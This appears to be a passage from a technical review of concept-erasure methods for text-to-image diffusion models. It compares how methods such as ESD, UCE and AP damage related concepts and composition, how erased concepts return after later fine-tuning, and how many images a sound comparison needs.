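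The test concepts should include some that share only a colour or a shape with the target. Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, who is yellow, and then prompted for bananas. The unedited model produced a banana in 8 of 10 images, compared with 2 after erasure with ESD and 1 with Receler, an adversarially trained relative of ESD. UCE produced bananas in 6 of 10, a drop that could easily be chance with so few images. ESD also reduced lemons from 9 images to 3.

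### The tally of wins and losses

Pham and colleagues summarise their results as 37 wins, 6 ties and 7 losses for added contexts. These 50 entries cover five methods and five kinds of target, with erasure and preservation counted separately. Added contexts win an entry if they improve more than half of its measures, and tie if as many measures improve as get worse.

This majority rule gives every change equal weight, whatever its size. The 36-point rise in the GPT-score for preserved celebrities with AP counts as one win, and so does the 0.2-point rise in the score for preserved characters with AGE. ACE's 18-point drop in PSR-5 for the five objects counts as one loss.

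The rule also treats all measures as equally important. UCE therefore wins on celebrity preservation, even though the faces became less recognisable.

One entry in the tally does not follow the rule. UCE's erasure of Mario is listed as a tie, although both erasure measures (CLIP-i and the GPT-score) got worse with added contexts. The correct total is 37 wins, 5 ties and 8 losses.

The total also doesn't show where the losses occurred. ESD and AP had none. Three of the five methods lost on object preservation, and AGE and ACE also lost on erasing an artist's style. The total excludes the single-object tests, so it omits ACE's 24-point drop in PSR-5 for the cassette player, the largest in the study.

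For a single edit, limits set in advance are more useful than a count of wins. For example, a developer might accept at most 5% failures on the bare name and a 3-point loss on related concepts, and reject any edit that exceeds either limit.

### Whether the rest of the prompt survives

A model can draw every object correctly on its own and still fail to combine them. It may colour the wrong object, draw three cups instead of four or put the dog on the wrong side of the chair. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors after 17 methods had removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used two standard benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, and left out prompts that named the erased concept.

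The table shows five of the methods. The colour and spatial scores come from T2I-CompBench++ and run from 0 to 1. The colour score measures attribute binding, which means giving each object its own colour, as in "a green banana and a brown dog".

| Model | Nudity removed | Both objects drawn | Counting correct | Colour | Spatial relations | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 35.1% | 28.1% | 0.357 | 0.117 | 17.9 |
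| ACE | 99.5% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 0.351 | 0.080 | 18.3 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 0.351 | 0.092 | 18.2 |
| AP | 93.0% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 0.325 | 0.070 | 17.5 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 0.260 | 0.086 | 18.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 19.9% | 25.9% | 0.171 | 0.052 | 18.5 |

FID did not detect most of this damage. AP's FID was slightly better than the unedited model's, although AP lost a quarter of its ability to draw two objects together. ESD lost almost a third, and its FID hardly changed. All five methods drew single objects about as well as before, at 90% to 94%, so a test with one object per prompt would not have detected the damage either.

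Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that erasure and composition consistently trade off. ACE is an exception. It removed almost all the nudity and its average score on T2I-CompBench++ stayed the same, although its spatial score fell by 31%.

The spatial results warrant caution because the unedited model was already poor at spatial relations. All the reported changes on GenEval's separate test of object positions are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that the unedited model got only 13 images right. UCE's drop of 38.5% would then be a loss of five images.

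A different test checks prompts that do contain the target. Moon and colleagues call it *selective alignment*, and it works as follows.

1. A language model lists every physical thing in the prompt except the target.
2. It writes a question about each one, such as whether the image contains a bicycle.
3. A vision-language model answers the questions for the edited model's image.
4. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

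Kumari and colleagues' method scored highest, at 60.1%, compared with 54.8% for ESD and 49.7% for Receler. It trains on matched pairs, so this result is consistent with the argument for pairing, though the methods differ in many other ways. The unedited model scored only 56.4%. Moon and colleagues suspect that because it also has to draw the target, it has more difficulty drawing everything else. An edited model can therefore beat the original on this test without being better at composition.

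Neither study tested Diversified Unlearning, for which selective alignment would be a particularly good test.

### Return after later training

People often train a downloaded model further, for instance so that it can draw their own dog. This can bring back an erased concept even if the new training pictures don't contain it.

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on ten related concepts, one after another. When the erased concept was "golf ball", these included golf clubs, tennis balls and piano keyboards. They used 50 generated pictures for each concept, and a classifier removed any that showed a golf ball.

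*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a milder test, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It fine-tuned each edited model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog. The table gives the results for DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject.

| Erased concept | Later training | Method | Concept present before | Concept present after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | Ten related concepts | ESD | 0% | 54% |
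| Golf ball | Ten related concepts | UCE | 1% | 11% |
| Golf ball | Ten related concepts | Receler | 0% | 4% |
| Van Gogh's style | Ten other styles | ESD | 8% | 44% |
| Van Gogh's style | Ten other styles | UCE | 31% | 53% |
| Nudity | Ten related concepts | ESD | 24% | 73% |
| Nudity | Ten related concepts | Receler | 0% | 61% |
| Gun | Four dog pictures | ESD | 2% | 24% |
| Gun | Four dog pictures | UCE | 8% | 10% |
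| Nudity | Four dog pictures | UCE | 28% | 54% |

No method in the table was durable for every target. Receler held up well for golf balls but not for nudity, and UCE held up for golf balls and guns but not for nudity or Van Gogh.

Pass/fail thresholds can hide such failures. George and colleagues count a concept as revived only when both the detection rate and the CLIP score cross a threshold. By that rule, nudity never counted as revived after Receler, even though the detection rate was 61%.

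Li and colleagues also provide evidence on whether varied training material makes an edit last. Their method, SHACE, trains on blended prompts from a prompt bank like TICoE's and on pictures of the target. It leaves unchanged the 30 attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) that change least during ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced a gun when the researchers removed one part of the method.

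| Version | After the edit | After training on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0% | 6% |
| Without the blended prompts and pictures | 2% | 8% |
| Without protected heads | 0% | 34% |
| With 30 random heads protected instead | 2% | 4% |

Varied material alone did not make the edit last, since guns came back in 34% of images when no heads were protected. Protecting some of the weights made it last. On ordinary prompts, protecting random heads worked as well as protecting carefully chosen ones, so the explanation based on stable heads is less convincing than the method itself. Deliberate attacks, however, succeeded more often when the protected heads were random.

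Neither study varied the number of prompts, so it remains unknown whether an edit with 50 prompts lasts longer than one with 5.

Pham and colleagues tested Diversified Unlearning against attempts to recover erased concepts. Adding contexts made most of these attempts less successful for ESD, AP and UCE, but the results for AGE were mixed.

### How many images a comparison needs

Suppose two edited models fail to remove the target in a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of images. The number of independent images needed from each model is roughly

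$$n\approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary 5% significance test.

| Failure rates | Images per model |
|---|---|
| 26% and 12% | 120 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 18% and 15% | 2,400 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

The first row matches TICoE's results for "gun" with banks of 10 and 20 prompts, each of which probably came from only 50 images. For the preservation scores of about 87% in the Cavill test, detecting a 3-point difference takes up to 2,000 images per model, and detecting a 1-point difference takes up to 18,000. Pham and colleagues used 1,500. A model with no failures in 50 images could still have a true failure rate of about 6%.

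Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than independent ones. With $m$ images per prompt and a correlation ρ between them, the effective number of images is the total divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. George and colleagues generated five images for each of 20 prompts. If ρ is 0.3, an assumed value, their 100 images are equivalent to about 45 independent ones. The 200 images from the single description of Mario would be equivalent to about three as evidence about descriptions in general. New prompts therefore add more information than new seeds. Using the same prompts and seeds for both models also removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

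More images cannot make up for having only one training run. Suppose scores from repeated runs with the same set size have a standard deviation of 2 points. Detecting a true difference of 4 points between two sizes then takes about six runs at each size, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 17. At ESD's 44 minutes per run, the 34 runs needed to detect the smaller difference take about 25 hours. Each run should use a freshly drawn set of prompts as well as a new training seed, so that the results include the variation due to which prompts were drawn.

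Test prompts also need to stay separate from the training sets. Pham and colleagues give "A photo of Henry Cavill gesturing" as an example of both a training prompt and a test prompt. Removing exact duplicates is easy but leaves near-duplicates, so it is safer to reserve whole types of context for testing. For example, if the training prompts show Cavill performing everyday actions, the test could place him in film scenes, group portraits and magazine covers.

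### Which image models the findings cover

Most of the evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net.

| Finding | Image model |
|---|---|
| Similar results with 5 to 50 prompts for Cavill | Stable Diffusion |
| Matched pairs preserve more than one-sided prompts | Stable Diffusion |
| Twenty prompts remove nudity better than eight | Flux |
| Damage to composition | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
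| Damage to concepts that share a colour | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Return after later training | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 |

Li and colleagues also tested SHACE on version 2.0, where guns returned in only 2% of images.

These methods need changes to work on some newer models. Flux has separate weights for text and images in at least part of its network. Single-stream models such as Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0 join the text tokens and image patches into one sequence and process both with the same weights. An edit that changes how the model handles "Cavill" therefore also changes how it processes every image patch. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Z-Erase* that when they fine-tuned Z-Image Turbo directly with existing methods, the model produced only noise.

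Their remedy is to apply the original matrix $W$ to image patches and the edited matrix $W+\Delta W$ to text tokens during generation. With this change, the older methods work again, but their side effects can differ from those on Stable Diffusion. The table compares nudity removal in Jiang and colleagues' tests with Pham and colleagues' results. Each cell gives the values before and after the edit.

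| Method | Stable Diffusion: exposed body parts | Stable Diffusion: FID | Z-Image Turbo: exposed body parts | Z-Image Turbo: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 743 → 253 | 14.0 → 14.9 | 649 → 157 | 26.3 → 38.4 |
| AP | 743 → 355 | 14.0 → 14.7 | 649 → 268 | 26.3 → 27.3 |
| ESD | 743 → 377 | 14.0 → 14.7 | 649 → 362 | 26.3 → 32.0 |

The two studies calculated FID on different numbers of images, so only large differences matter. UCE barely affected image quality on Stable Diffusion but damaged it badly on Z-Image Turbo. AP did little harm on either.

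Z-Erase reduced the number of exposed body parts to 161 with almost no change in FID. It gives preservation more weight whenever the edit damages other content beyond a set limit. It also shuffles the words of its training prompts so that the edit does not depend on where the target's name appears.

That shuffling is a simple kind of prompt variety, but Jiang and colleagues did not vary the number of prompts or compare matched pairs with one-sided ones. There is reason to expect different results in a single-stream model, because its text tokens also take in information from the image, so the vector for "Cavill" changes as the image is generated. A closed-form method can't treat that vector as one fixed embedding, and the number of prompts needed to cover a concept may also change. On such a model, 20 matched pairs are only a first guess, and the small trial with sets of 10, 20 and 40 needs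 repeating.
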